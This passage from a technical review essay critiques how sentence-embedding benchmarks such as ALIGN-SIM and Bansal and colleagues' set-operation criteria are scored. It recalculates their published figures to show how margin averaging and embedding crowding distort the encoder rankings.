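where r is the encoder's average cosine for random pairs. But the average raw cosines for synonym pairs varied much less than α, which ranged from 0.005 to 0.95. With one word replaced, they lay between about 0.88 and 1, and even with three replaced, none fell below about 0.7. The product therefore mostly reflects α. Ranking the 13 encoders by α alone reproduces their order on the Quora questions with one word replaced, except that two neighbours swap places, and the same is true of the negation test.

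A different correction uses the same baseline to ask how far a synonym pair has moved from random similarity towards identity. Dividing a published score by α gives back the raw cosine c, and the corrected value is (c − r) / (1 − r). For the Quora questions with one word replaced, the results are as follows:

| | SentEval average | Semantic distinction (% passing, Quora) | Synonym score, published | Synonym score, recalculated |
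|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 86.9 | 91.1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| USE | 83.4 | 85.4 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-3 | 87.6 | 68.2 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| GPT3-Ada | 90.2 | 60.5 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| OpenELM | 87.9 | 58.4 | 0.22 | 0.89 |

After recalculation, the large differences disappear, and 12 of the 13 encoders score between 0.82 and 0.90. The published figures for the other encoder, Bloom, are too coarse to recalculate. With three words replaced, 11 of the 12 score between about 0.6 and 0.75, while LLaMA-2 scores much lower, at about 0.4. The original scores show that some encoders are far more crowded than others, but not that those encoders handle synonyms badly.

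### Asking people instead

Mahajan and colleagues decided themselves what a human reader would expect, whereas Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, collect people's judgements. Each question on their website shows two pairs of items, either single words or pictures that stand for them, and asks which pair is more similar. An encoder matches a person's judgement when the pair the person chose has the higher cosine. This test needs no margin, and compressing all the cosines into a narrower range doesn't affect the result if their order stays the same.

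In the first release, 115 adults recruited through social media answered 25 questions each, giving 2,875 judgements on 872 different comparisons. Guessing would give an agreement score of 0.5. Seven text encoders scored between 0.57 and 0.69 on comparisons between words, with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large highest. Five encoders that handle both text and pictures averaged between 0.52 and 0.57 across words, pictures and mixtures of the two. They did best on pictures alone, and some fell below 0.5 on words alone.

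Whether 0.69 is low depends on how much people agree with one another. When exactly two people judged the same comparison, they made the same choice only 52.8% of the time. Nearly all of those comparisons mixed words with pictures, because the 672 mixed comparisons received only 917 judgements in total. The 100 word comparisons received about nine judgements each, and the 100 picture comparisons about ten. On comparisons with at least 11 judgements, people leaned one way, with an average spread equivalent to a split of roughly 72 to 28, but they were never unanimous.

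Li and colleagues regard the disagreement as real differences in how people understand similarity. The random pairing of words probably contributes too, since many questions must require people to choose the more similar of two unrelated pairs. Single words also can't show how an encoder combines meanings, and the site's extension to sentences is still only planned.

### Are interpretability and accuracy independent?

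Bansal and colleagues call interpretability and accuracy two "orthogonal axes" of evaluation. Their evidence is that small sentence encoders did best on their set-based criteria, while large language models lead the popular benchmarks. This shows that the two rankings can differ, but it doesn't establish that interpretability and accuracy are independent.

ALIGN-SIM reports both benchmark and structural scores for the same 13 encoders, which allows a rough check of whether the two are related. The correlation between the SentEval average and the share of Quora pairs that pass the semantic distinction test is 0.04. With so few encoders, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, and leaving out the two encoders with the lowest SentEval averages lowers the correlation to −0.38. The data rule out a close positive relationship, but they are consistent with no relationship or a moderate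 one in either direction.

The two scores also treat crowding differently. SentEval fits a readout, which can compensate for a shift that all the vectors share, whereas the semantic distinction test uses raw cosines and fixed margins. Random pairs from GPT3-Ada, for example, average a cosine of 0.73, which leaves little room to pass the larger margins even if the encoder orders sentences well. The low correlation may therefore reflect SentEval's use of a readout more than any general separation between structure and usefulness. A retrieval benchmark would be a fairer comparison because it also relies on raw cosines.

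If the two axes were independent, the tie-break would be less appealing. There would be no reason to expect the more orderly encoder to perform better on the next task, so choosing it would make sense only for someone who values readable geometry for its own sake.

### Why should a useful space match intuition?

The main objection to intuitive criteria is that a space can be useful without looking sensible to people. As the previous section showed, spaces with very different geometry can give the same predictions. Bansal and colleagues don't claim that an encoder must meet their criteria to be effective, and they concede that some relationships may be non-linear, so that only a learned transformation can recover them.

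What seems intuitive also depends on what the encoder is for. "Prices rose" and "Prices fell" have opposite meanings, so an encoder must keep them apart to pass the antonym test. But someone sorting a newspaper archive by topic would want them together.

The best argument for simple structural criteria is that many users already assume a particular geometry. Anyone who searches by cosine similarity assumes that texts with closer vectors are more relevant. A researcher who scores words along a size direction assumes that size varies along a straight line. A structural test can check such an assumption before anyone relies on it. But this justifies a criterion only when the use depends on the property being tested. For example, ranking search results by cosine similarity doesn't require the vector for two sentences' shared content to lie between the vectors for the sentences. A more ambitious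 argument is that a model needs orderly geometry to handle new combinations of familiar parts, but that claim requires separate evidence.

### Four demands on a criterion

A test called "synonym replacement" may not measure the handling of synonyms. The degree to which a score supports claims about the thing in its name is called construct validity. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers measure traits such as personality that they can't observe directly. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the core of the original 1955 formulation was that a measure should correlate with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from measures of different things (discriminant validity). *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* (2022) applied these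 ideas to embeddings, whose individual coordinates have no meaning fixed in advance.

Many AI benchmarks are published without evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% offered such evidence, while 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The paper's recommendations are for benchmarks, but they suggest four requirements for a structural criterion.

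**An encoder can fail it.** Some possible result should count against the encoder, and ideally a simple encoder known to lack the property does fail. In the jumbling test, an encoder that only counts words fails at every margin, because it gives a jumbled sentence exactly the same vector as the original, with a cosine of 1, and no paraphrase can be closer than that. The synonym test in ALIGN-SIM requires "high" similarity without saying how high, so the reader has to judge what counts as failure.

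**It separates models.** A criterion that every encoder passes, or every encoder fails, may be correct but can't help anyone choose between them. Differences between scores must also exceed the uncertainty in them, which is why Bean and colleagues ask for error estimates. In *Aligned Machine*, the word scores are based on 100 comparisons. If each comparison counts once, an agreement of 0.65 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the benchmark can't reliably rank most of the seven text encoders. Bansal and colleagues list how well their own criteria distinguish models as an open question.

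**It ignores irrelevant changes.** Bean and colleagues describe this as measuring the phenomenon and only the phenomenon. Some irrelevant changes affect the vectors. Doubling every embedding, for instance, shouldn't alter a verdict about meaning. A criterion based on cosine similarity meets that requirement, but one based on straight-line distance with a fixed margin doesn't. Adding the same vector to every embedding can change cosine similarity, as the toy space in the first section and the factor α both show. Other irrelevant changes affect the texts, such as the number of words that an edit replaces. Which changes are irrelevant depends on how the embeddings are used. A shift common to all the vectors matters to someone who applies a fixed cosine threshold, but a fitted readout can undo it.

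**It agrees with independent evidence.** *On affine homotopy between language encoders* (2024) sets a similar standard for measures of how alike two encoders are. Such a measure should need no task but still be informative about performance on tasks. A leaderboard average is a poor check, for the reason given in the first section. Better evidence would come from people's judgements of the same property, a second test that measures it differently, or a new task that requires it. For example, a word-order criterion should predict which encoders can distinguish "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse", but it needn't predict which ones sort film reviews well.

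## Do sentence embeddings behave like sets when texts overlap, differ or are merged?

The intersection of two sets contains what is in both, the union contains what is in either, and the difference contains what is in the first but not the second. In 2018, Karmaker Santu, Geigle and colleagues proposed in *SOFSAT* to apply these operations to the content of texts. They imagined a small programming language, similar to a database query language. If A, B and C are three newspapers' reports of the same event, then A − (B ∪ C) would give the statements that only the first newspaper made, which might reveal its slant. If a paper has four reviews, the union of the intersections of every pair would contain each concern that at least two reviewers raised.

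The proposal left open how to represent the texts. The simplest version treats each text as a set of keywords and uses ordinary set operations. But Karmaker Santu and colleagues point out that this ignores word order, as adding word vectors does. Their position paper lists embeddings among the alternatives but tests none of them. In 2025 Bansal and colleagues, including Karmaker Santu, tested whether existing encoders already place sentences where the set operations predict they should be.

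### The three operations on sentences

Take two sentences:

- A: "Maria sold her car and bought a bicycle."
- B: "Maria sold her car and moved to Oslo."

| Operation | What the result expresses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TextOverlap(A, B) | What A and B have in common | Maria sold her car. |
| TextDifference(A, B) | What A adds to B | Maria bought a bicycle. |
| TextDifference(B, A) | What B adds to A | Maria moved to Oslo. |
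| TextUnion(A, B) | Everything in A or B | Maria sold her car, bought a bicycle and moved to Oslo. |

As with sets, the order of A and B matters only for the difference. Unlike a set difference, though, the difference between two sentences can keep content they share. A strict difference would remove Maria too, since both sentences mention her, but a sentence needs a subject. In Bansal and colleagues' example, two sentences describe a walk in the park, and their "difference" still mentions the walk.

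Someone writes the result of each operation as an ordinary sentence, and the encoder embeds that sentence without performing the operation itself. The test measures where the new vector lies relative to the vectors for A and B.

### Six criteria

In the table, A and B are the embeddings of the two input sentences, and O, D and U are the embeddings of their overlap, difference and union. The symbol ∠ means the angle between two vectors, ε is a margin, and θ is a small angle. A prime, as in O′, marks a vector projected onto the plane of A and B.

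| | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Sim(A, O) − Sim(A, B) ≥ ε₁ and Sim(B, O) − Sim(A, B) ≥ ε₂ | O contains only shared content, while A and B each add something of their own |
| C2 | ∠(O′, A) + ∠(O′, B) ≈ ∠(A, B) | Shared content should lie between the two sentences |
| C3 | Sim(A, D) − Sim(B, D) ≥ ε₁ and Sim(A, B) − Sim(B, D) ≥ ε₂ | D should contain nothing from B |
| C4 | Sim(A − B, D) − Sim(A − B, B) ≥ ε | Subtracting the vectors should approximate subtracting the content |
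| C5 | ∠(A, D′) < θ | No separate reason given, but all of D's content comes from A |
| C6 | U′ lies near the longer of A and B, or in the middle if their lengths are similar | Offered as a hypothesis |

C1 is the overlap test from the first section. C3 applies similar reasoning to the difference, "Maria bought a bicycle", which should be more similar to A than to B. B should also be more similar to A than to the bicycle sentence, because A and B share the sale of the car.

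C4 borrows from word analogies, in which the difference between two word vectors represents a relation. In the toy space from the first section, "The dog barked and ran" (A) lies at (4, 3) and "The dog barked and slept" (B) at (3, 4), so A − B is (1, −1). "The dog ran" is the sum of "the dog" (2, 1) and "and ran" (1, 0), which is (3, 1). A − B has a cosine of 0.45 with "The dog ran" and −0.14 with B, so the encoder passes C4 at any margin up to 0.59.

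Even in this perfectly additive space, A − B doesn't equal D. The subtraction removes "the dog", which D still contains, and adds a negative amount of "and slept". *Constructing Set-Compositional and Negated Representations for First-Stage Ranking* (Krasakis, Yates and Kanoulas, 2025) describes the same problem in search. The paper's encoder gives every word in its vocabulary its own coordinate. Suppose "birds of Colombia" has a weight of 1 for *birds*, *fly*, *Andes* and *Colombia*, while "birds of Venezuela" has *Venezuela* in place of *Colombia*. Plain subtraction leaves *Colombia* at 1 and *Venezuela* at −1, but *birds* cancels out of the query. To avoid this, the paper subtracts only the words of B that don't occur in A. This method doesn't work for ordinary embeddings, because their coordinates don't stand for words.

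### Projecting onto a plane

C2, C5 and C6 compare directions within a plane. Two vectors that don't lie along the same line span a plane, even in a space with thousands of dimensions, but a third vector will usually stick out of it. Projection removes the part that sticks out. For a vector V and the plane of A and B, the calculation has three steps:

1. Scale A to length 1: b₁ = A / ‖A‖.
2. Remove from B the part that lies along b₁, leaving B − (B · b₁) b₁, and scale the result to length 1 to get b₂.
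3. Add up the parts of V that lie along these two directions: V′ = (V · b₁) b₁ + (V · b₂) b₂.

Bansal and colleagues' printed formula omits the vector after each bracket. This is probably an error in the write-up and not in their code, because the last line as printed gives a single number, and angles are measured between vectors.

For example, let A = (2, 0, 0), B = (3, 4, 0) and O = (2, 1, 2). Then b₁ is (1, 0, 0). Removing (3, 0, 0) from B leaves (0, 4, 0), so b₂ is (0, 1, 0), and O′ = (2, 1, 0). The angle between A and B is 53.1°, and O′ is 26.6° from each of them. The two smaller angles add up to the larger one, so O meets C2. If O′ were outside the wedge between A and B, the sum would be larger than the angle between them. But O is 48.2° from both A and B, much further than O′ is. If the last coordinate of O were 200 instead of 2, O would be almost at right angles to both sentences,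 but O′ would not change.

C6 depends on the lengths of A and B as well as their directions. Vector addition would produce the pattern C6 describes. The sum of two vectors at right angles lies about 6° from the longer one if their lengths are 10 and 1, and 45° from both if their lengths are equal.

### A dataset built from news stories

The samples come from the sentences that Bansal and colleagues fused with GPT-3.5, taken from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each run of three sentences gives two fusions, S₁ (the first and second) and S₂ (the second and third). These five sentences supply all the samples:

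| Operation | Inputs | Result | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | S₁ and S₂ | The middle sentence | 37,292 |
| Union | Two neighbouring sentences | Their fusion | 74,582 |
| Difference | A fusion and one of its two sources | The other source | 79,824 in total |
| Difference | One fusion and the other fusion | The outer sentence found only in the first | (included above) |

Fusions are easy to generate this way, but the results depend on their quality. The prompt set a limit of half the two sentences' combined word count, so a "union" was meant to be no longer than the average input and had to leave out some content. GPT-3.5 also made mistakes. In one fusion, it attributed a match played by England to Germany. The original sentences said that Germany was among the favourites for a football tournament and that England's under-21 team had last played at a certain stadium in 2012, beating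 Belgium 4–0.

Three annotators gave that fusion 0 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree that the result is correct) to 4 (strongly agree). Two or three annotators with experience in language processing rated each of 400 samples per operation. The average rating was 2.77, between "neutral" and "agree", with unions highest at about 3. Bansal and colleagues call this above satisfactory. The samples are good enough for comparing averages over thousands of them, but a fair number must be wrong, and failing on those is not evidence of a flaw in the encoder.

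Difference samples only make sense if neighbouring sentences have little in common, so Bansal and colleagues embedded the neighbours with "various sentence encoder models" and kept only pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.25. Each trio of sentences can yield six difference samples, so the 37,292 trios could have produced about 224,000. Roughly a third remained after this filtering.

This filter may have biased the comparison. In four of the six arrangements, B and D are neighbouring sentences, and an encoder does better on C3 when it gives B and D a low similarity. Any encoder used for filtering would have an advantage, because the filter kept only pairs which that encoder already placed far apart. The paper doesn't name the filtering encoders. The average cosine between B and D was about 0.2 for USE and the two SBERT models, which did best on C3, and at least 0.42 for all the others.

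### How the encoders scored

The study covered 16 encoders. Seven are older or smaller "classical" models, including USE, two versions of SBERT, and SimCSE, which were all trained to embed sentences. The other nine are large language models. Most of these were trained only to predict the next word, with the exception of GPT3-Ada2, a commercial embedding model from OpenAI. For models built on the transformer, the standard architecture of current language models, Bansal and colleagues averaged the final-layer vectors of all the tokens in a sentence.

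C1, C3 and C4 require margins, and Bansal and colleagues averaged the pass rates over many values instead of choosing one. For C1, which has two margins, they took 132 values for each between the smallest and largest differences in similarity across all samples and encoders, then averaged over all 17,424 combinations. They did the same for C3 and averaged C4 over a range of values for its single margin. The percentages can therefore be used to compare encoders, but they aren't the pass rates at any particular margin.

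| | C1 (overlap) | C3 (difference) | C4 (subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT-mini | 28.96 | 34.80 | 76.14 |
| SBERT-L | 28.67 | 32.97 | 74.75 |
| USE | 28.07 | 31.86 | 74.01 |
| SimCSE | 26.91 | 26.66 | 69.59 |
| OLMo | 25.18 | 20.10 | 62.21 |
| GPT3-Ada2 | 25.15 | 16.53 | 56.16 |
| Qwen | 24.12 | 14.05 | 49.45 |
| RoBERTa | 24.00 | 12.29 | 42.83 |

SBERT-mini, one of the smallest models, leads on all three criteria, and the top four sentence encoders beat every large language model. OLMo is the best of the large models on each criterion. The gaps on C1 are small, with all 16 encoders scoring between 23.9% and 29.0%. Scores are higher on C4 than on C3, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that C4 is easier to satisfy. C3 also requires two conditions at once, while C4 requires only one.

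For C3, both average differences in similarity have the expected positive sign in all 16 encoders, though their size varies. The encoders did worse on C1. In nine of the 16, S₁ was on average slightly more similar to S₂ than to the sentence that the two share. Style may be the reason, since GPT-3.5 wrote both fusions and a journalist wrote the shared sentence. In all 16 encoders, S₂ was closer than S₁ to the shared sentence. That sentence came first in the prompt for S₂ and second in the prompt for S₁, so GPT-3.5 may have kept more of whichever sentence came first.

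The paper repeats the C3 test with a normalised form of straight-line distance and reports the same trend as with cosine, but its published numbers don't show that trend. SBERT-mini's score barely changes, at 34.75%, while SimCSE's rises from 26.66% to 98.28% and RoBERTa's from 12.29% to 95.23%. Eight encoders score above 77% and the other eight below 35%. The most likely explanation is that the paper used different ranges of margins for the two groups, in which case the table can't be used to rank them against each other.

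The angle criteria gave nearly identical results for all encoders. With GPT3-Ada2, the projected overlap lay between the two inputs in 99.79% of samples, as C2 requires, and the projected difference clustered around A, as C5 requires. Bansal and colleagues judged C5 and C6 from histograms, without fixing the size of θ.

For the union, the results showed only one of the three cases that C6 distinguishes. The two input vectors always had similar lengths, and the union lay in the middle. The published dot products of SBERT-mini, SBERT-L, USE and GPT3-Ada2 equal their cosines, which indicates that these encoders give every vector a length of 1, so no other case was possible for them. The part of C6 about unequal lengths therefore remains untested.

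### Why did the smaller encoders do better?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the SBERT models consistently show set-like behaviour, while language models that they describe as a thousand times larger show less of it. They suggest that the training objective may explain the difference, since the classical encoders were trained to produce useful embeddings and most of the large models were trained to predict the next word.

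RoBERTa's results support this explanation. It is a small model that learned to fill in missing words, not to embed sentences, and it scores lowest of all on C3 and C4. But training for embeddings can't be the whole explanation, because InferSent, LASER and GPT3-Ada2 were also built to produce embeddings, and all three score below 19% on C3, about the level of the ordinary language models. The classical group's advantage comes from four of its seven members.

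The study also does not show that large models make worse sentence encoders than small ones, because it includes no large open model fine-tuned to compare texts, such as E5-Mistral. Averaging the final layer of a model trained for another purpose is a common but weak way to get an embedding.

Bansal and colleagues note that their study covers only single sentences and that some cases of C6 are missing. These limitations add to the two in the previous section (possible non-linear relationships and the criteria's unexamined power to distinguish models). As a next step, the researchers propose training an encoder with the set properties as constraints.

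### Set operations in search

A search engine could use set operations directly. Liu (2024), in *SetCSE*, lets a user describe a topic by a set of example sentences instead of a single query. The similarity of a sentence x to a set S is its average cosine with the members of S. To "intersect" a collection A with the example set B, the system sorts the sentences in A by their similarity to B, highest first. To subtract C, it puts the sentences least similar to C first. For A ∩ B \ C, the score of a sentence x is

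SIM(x, B) − SIM(x, C)

The result is a ranking of A, so A ∩ B differs from B ∩ A, unlike in TextOverlap or an ordinary intersection. Before ranking, Liu fine-tunes the encoder to push sentences from different example sets apart. Fine-tuning with 20 examples per topic raised scores by an average of 38% for intersection and 18% for difference. On news headlines, for instance, a SimCSE model's accuracy rose from 55% to 77%. These experiments tested one category at a time, so "intersection" meant finding the headlines on one topic. They show that fine-tuning separates topics better, but they don't test whether the vectors can combine two requirements.

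Queries with several conditions are a harder test. In the test of Bansal and colleagues, the encoder receives only finished sentences, whereas a query such as "films set in Libya, but not in Tunisia" includes the operation, and the encoder has to produce a vector near the right documents. In *LogiCoL*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared this query with "films that are set in Libya and Tunisia". No film can satisfy both, but a conventionally trained encoder gave documents almost the same scores for the two queries (correlation 0.88). They conclude that such encoders in effect treat every connective as "or".

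Their remedy resembles the constraints that Bansal and colleagues propose. Training uses groups of queries that share their parts but differ in the connective. One penalty applies when a document scores high for "A and B" but low for A alone, and another when the same documents score high for two mutually exclusive queries. The correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.13, but retrieval improved less. For one encoder, GTE-base, the share of relevant documents that appeared in the first hundred results rose from 23% to 27% for "and" queries and from 18% to 21% for "not" queries, but fell from 14% to 12% for "or" queries. Most of the benefit came from grouping related queries in training. In a separate comparison of two encoders, the penalties added less than half a percentage point.

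Degenhart, Timman and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval*, tested whether such gains carry over to other material. They used QUEST, the collection of Wikipedia queries on which Shen and colleagues had trained, and then built LIMIT+ by adding "and", "or" and "not" to the queries of LIMIT, the dataset of people's likes described earlier. A typical query asks who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams. The scores are the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first hundred results:

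| | QUEST | LIMIT, one condition | LIMIT+, mostly combined conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GritLM (one vector per text) | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| LogiCoL (one vector per text) | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Degenhart and colleagues infer that the good results on QUEST come from topical associations rather than from satisfying the conditions. The collapse on LIMIT+ may have a simpler cause, since the middle column shows that GritLM and LogiCoL already fail when the query contains a single condition. Their failure on combined conditions therefore reveals little about set operations. QUEST is more informative because the encoders handle its simple queries reasonably well. On a measure that also takes the ranking of results into account, GritLM's score falls from about 0.35 with one condition to about 0.13 with three. Most systems do worse on "and" and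 "not" queries than on "or" queries.

For "A but not B", the vector arithmetic of Krasakis and colleagues scored 0.37 on LIMIT+ by the same measure, against 0.17 for the word-based encoder it builds on. But it scored only 0.09 for two conditions joined by "and", and 0.01 for three.

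## What do the set-operation scores measure?

SBERT-mini's score of 28.96% on the overlap criterion C1 is an average over thousands of margins, not a pass rate. The appendix to Bansal and colleagues' paper gives the mean cosines behind such scores, which are enough to work out what the scores measure. The calculations below use those cosines and don't appear in the paper.

### What averaging over margins does

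Take the first condition of C1 alone. Sample i has a gap gᵢ = Sim(A, O) − Sim(A, B), and it passes at margin ε if gᵢ ≥ ε. The 132 margins run from the smallest gap in any encoder, m, to the largest, M. If the margins are evenly spaced, sample i passes at a fraction (gᵢ − m) / (M − m) of them. Averaging over the samples replaces gᵢ with the mean gap ḡ:

average pass rate ≈ (ḡ − m) / (M − m)

Since m and M are the same for every encoder, the score is just the mean gap on a different scale. Suppose the margins run from −1 to 1. One encoder has a gap of 0.1 on all ten samples, and another has a gap of 1 on one sample and 0 on the other nine. At a margin of 0.05, the first passes every sample and the second passes one in ten. But both have a mean gap of 0.1, so both score 55% when the pass rate is averaged over all the margins.

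The published figures follow this formula closely. Adding the samples that met both conditions to those that met only the first gives the total for the first condition:

| | Mean gap | Total for first condition (%) | 50.10 + 64 × mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT-mini | 0.0478 | 53.18 | 53.16 |
| SimCSE | 0.0298 | 52.02 | 52.01 |
| GPT3-Ada2 | 0.0125 | 50.95 | 50.90 |
| RoBERTa | −0.0005 | 50.11 | 50.07 |
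| LLaMA3 | −0.0088 | 49.53 | 49.54 |

All 16 encoders lie within 0.05 percentage points of this line. For the first condition of the difference criterion C3, they lie within 0.15 points of a separate line.

The line also shows the range of margins Bansal and colleagues used. Its slope of 64 points per unit of cosine means that M − m is about 1.56, and its intercept then puts m near −0.78 and M near 0.78. So about half the margins were negative, although their definition of C1 requires non-negative margins. At a margin of −0.5, O can be much less similar to A than B is and still pass.

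An encoder that gave every sentence the same vector would therefore score about as well as RoBERTa and OpenELM. All its gaps would be zero, so it would pass the first condition at 50.1% of the margins and the second at about 47.9%. The two margins vary independently, so it would meet both conditions in 0.501 × 0.479, or 24.0%, of cases. RoBERTa scored 24.0% and OpenELM 23.93%. On C3, this encoder would score just under 12%, and RoBERTa scored 12.29%.

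### How crowding shrinks the gaps

A score that depends only on the mean gap also depends on how crowded the encoder is. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a vector that all sentences share and a part of its own, at right angles to the shared vector and always of the same length. If unrelated sentences have own parts with a cosine of 0, their embeddings have some cosine r that comes entirely from the shared vector. A pair whose own parts have cosine s then has the overall cosine

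r + (1 − r)s

Subtracting one such cosine from another cancels r but leaves the difference between the own parts multiplied by (1 − r). With r = 0.95, a gap of 0.40 between the own parts becomes a gap of only 0.02 between the cosines. Subtracting the random-pair average from each cosine, as Ethayarajh does, can't restore the gap, because that average cancels too.

Real encoders can have a large shared vector. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of 38 models. The average had a length of 0.19 for the model that Bansal and colleagues call SBERT-mini and 0.85 for a large multilingual E5 model. When embeddings have length 1, the square of this number is the average cosine between random sentences, which is about 0.04 for SBERT-mini and 0.72 for E5. In the E5 model, the average across ten languages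 had a cosine of 0.97 with the average for English alone, which suggests that the shared vector reflects the encoder more than the texts.

C3 scores follow crowding almost exactly. B and D, the second input and the difference sentence, should have little in common. The 16 encoders rank almost the same by C3 score as by how low their average cosine between B and D is, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Part of this agreement is built in, because both conditions of C3 subtract that cosine. But the encoders also differ on random sentence pairs, which play no role in C3. Parupudi measured average cosines of 0.954 for RoBERTa and below 0.02 for both SBERT models. RoBERTa's cosine of 0.97 between B and D is therefore close to its average for random pairs.

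The correction used earlier for the synonym scores in ALIGN-SIM, (c − r) / (1 − r), can be applied here with the cosine between B and D as the baseline r. It amounts to dividing the first gap, Sim(A, D) − Sim(B, D), by 1 − Sim(B, D):

| | Average cosine of B and D | First C3 gap | Rescaled gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT-mini | 0.18 | 0.429 | 0.52 |
| GPT3-Ada2 | 0.79 | 0.109 | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa | 0.97 | 0.014 | 0.47 |
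| USE | 0.17 | 0.383 | 0.46 |
| OLMo | 0.57 | 0.178 | 0.41 |
| LASER | 0.58 | 0.154 | 0.36 |

SBERT-mini's gap was 31 times RoBERTa's before rescaling and is only about 10% larger than RoBERTa's afterwards. OLMo has the best published C3 score of the nine large models but ranks eighth among them after rescaling. The rescaled scores are approximate because they are ratios of averages, and rescaling can't remove the advantage of any encoder that helped to filter the difference samples.

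C1 allows a better comparison. The filter didn't touch the overlap samples, and the appendix gives the standard deviation of each gap as well as its mean. Crowding of the simple kind described above shrinks both by the same factor, so dividing the mean by the standard deviation removes its effect:

| | Sim(A, O) − Sim(A, B), standardised | Sim(B, O) − Sim(A, B), standardised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT3-Ada2 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
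| SBERT-mini | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| SBERT-L | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| USE | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| SimCSE | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| InferSent | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| OLMo | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| LASER | −0.03 | 0.25 |
| RoBERTa | −0.09 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA3 | −0.12 | 0.25 |

GPT3-Ada2 moves from the middle of the C1 ranking to the top, level with SBERT-mini, so the claim that small sentence encoders behave more like sets than large language models do is too broad. The scores support a narrower claim, that the best sentence encoders beat language models not tuned to produce embeddings. None of the eight untuned large models exceeds 0.02 on the first gap or 0.41 on the second. Bansal and colleagues' explanation, the training objective, is now more plausible than their published scores made it, because the only large model built for embeddings is also the only one that does well, although InferSent and LASER remain exceptions.

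Standardising works only if crowding affects all the sentences alike. The Word Embedding Association Test looks for bias by comparing how close two groups of words lie to two others, and its effect size is also a standardised difference in cosines. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) argues that crowding can inflate or compress this effect size when it affects some groups of words more than others. Crowding could also be uneven in the overlap samples, because GPT-3.5's fusions differ in style from the journalists' sentences.

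### When does a projection fall between A and B?

The angle criteria have a different weakness. C2 requires the projection of O onto the plane of A and B to lie between them. Let all three vectors have length 1, and let c = cos(A, B), p = cos(O, A) and q = cos(O, B), all positive. The projection can be written as O′ = αA + βB. Projecting doesn't change O's products with A and B, so

α + βc = p and αc + β = q

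Solving these gives

α = (p − cq) / (1 − c²) and β = (q − cp) / (1 − c²)

O′ lies between A and B when neither α nor β is negative, that is, when p ≥ cq and q ≥ cp. In one line:

c ≤ p/q ≤ 1/c

C2 depends only on the ratio of p to q, not their size. A sentence that is equally similar to A and B passes whether both cosines are 0.9 or 0.1. C2 is also a weaker test than C1 at a margin of zero. Any sample that passes C1 at that margin must pass C2, because p ≥ c implies p ≥ cq when q is at most 1, and the same holds with p and q exchanged.

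The test is weaker in a crowded space. If directions are evenly spread, the projection of an unrelated sentence is equally likely to point anywhere in the plane containing A and B. When A and B are 53° apart (c = 0.6), the projection falls between them about 15% of the time. In a crowded space, every cosine is high, so the ratio p/q stays near 1. Random pairs from GPT3-Ada have an average cosine of 0.73, so an unrelated sentence might have cosines of 0.74 with A and 0.70 with B. Their ratio is 1.06, and with c = 0.9 any ratio from 0.90 to 1.11 passes. GPT3-Ada2's pass rate of 99.79% on C2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often an unrelated sentence passes.

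C5 requires the projection of the difference sentence D to lie close to A. With p and q now standing for D's cosines with A and B, D′ points exactly along A when q = cp. For GPT3-Ada2, the average cosines give q = 0.79 and cp = 0.80, so the criterion looks satisfied. The same averages give these approximate angles:

| | From A to B | From A to D | From A to D′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT-mini | 54° | 53° | 20° |
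| GPT3-Ada2 | 27° | 26° | 2° |
| RoBERTa | 10° | 10° | 0.5° |

In GPT3-Ada2, D is about as far from A as B is. D appears close to A only because the projection discards most of the separation. The table also reverses the ranking on C3. With θ set at 5°, the averages for RoBERTa and GPT3-Ada2 would pass C5 and the average for SBERT-mini would fail. A "difference" sentence that repeated A without removing anything would have an angle of 0° and a perfect score.

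### What would an unrelated sentence score?

A test of set operations should fail when someone replaces the overlap, difference or union with a sentence from another article. Suppose the replacement is about equally similar to A and B, but less similar to either than they are to each other. At a margin of zero, the formulas predict the following:

| Criterion | Result with an unrelated sentence |
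|---|---|
| C1 (overlap) | Fails |
| C2 (overlap, projected) | Passes |
| C3 (difference) | Passes about half the time |
| C4 (subtraction) | Passes |
| C5 (difference, projected) | Lands midway between A and B, so fails if θ is small |
| C6 (union, projected) | Passes when A and B have similar lengths |

Of the three margin tests, only C1 reliably rejects an unrelated sentence. On C3, such a sentence easily meets the second condition and meets the first about half the time.

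C4 compares D and B with the vector A − B. For vectors of length 1, the difference between the two similarities is

(cos(A, D) − cos(B, D) + 1 − c) / √(2(1 − c))

The term 1 − c does not depend on D and arises because subtracting B makes the result point away from B. An unrelated sentence for which the first two terms cancel still gets √((1 − c) / 2). With SBERT-mini's average cosines, that is 0.45, compared with 0.93 for the real difference sentence. With RoBERTa's, it is 0.09, compared with 0.17. About half of what C4 measures would remain if D were unrelated to both inputs, which helps explain why C4 seemed easier than C3.

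### Repairing the scores

The simplest fix is to report the share of samples that pass at a margin of zero. This share depends only on which of two cosines is larger, so it stays the same under any increasing transformation of an encoder's cosines, including the shrinkage caused by a shared vector. Bansal and colleagues don't publish these rates, but if the gaps are normally distributed, the standardised values imply that about 67% of samples pass the first condition of C1 for GPT3-Ada2, 65% for SBERT-mini and 46% for RoBERTa.

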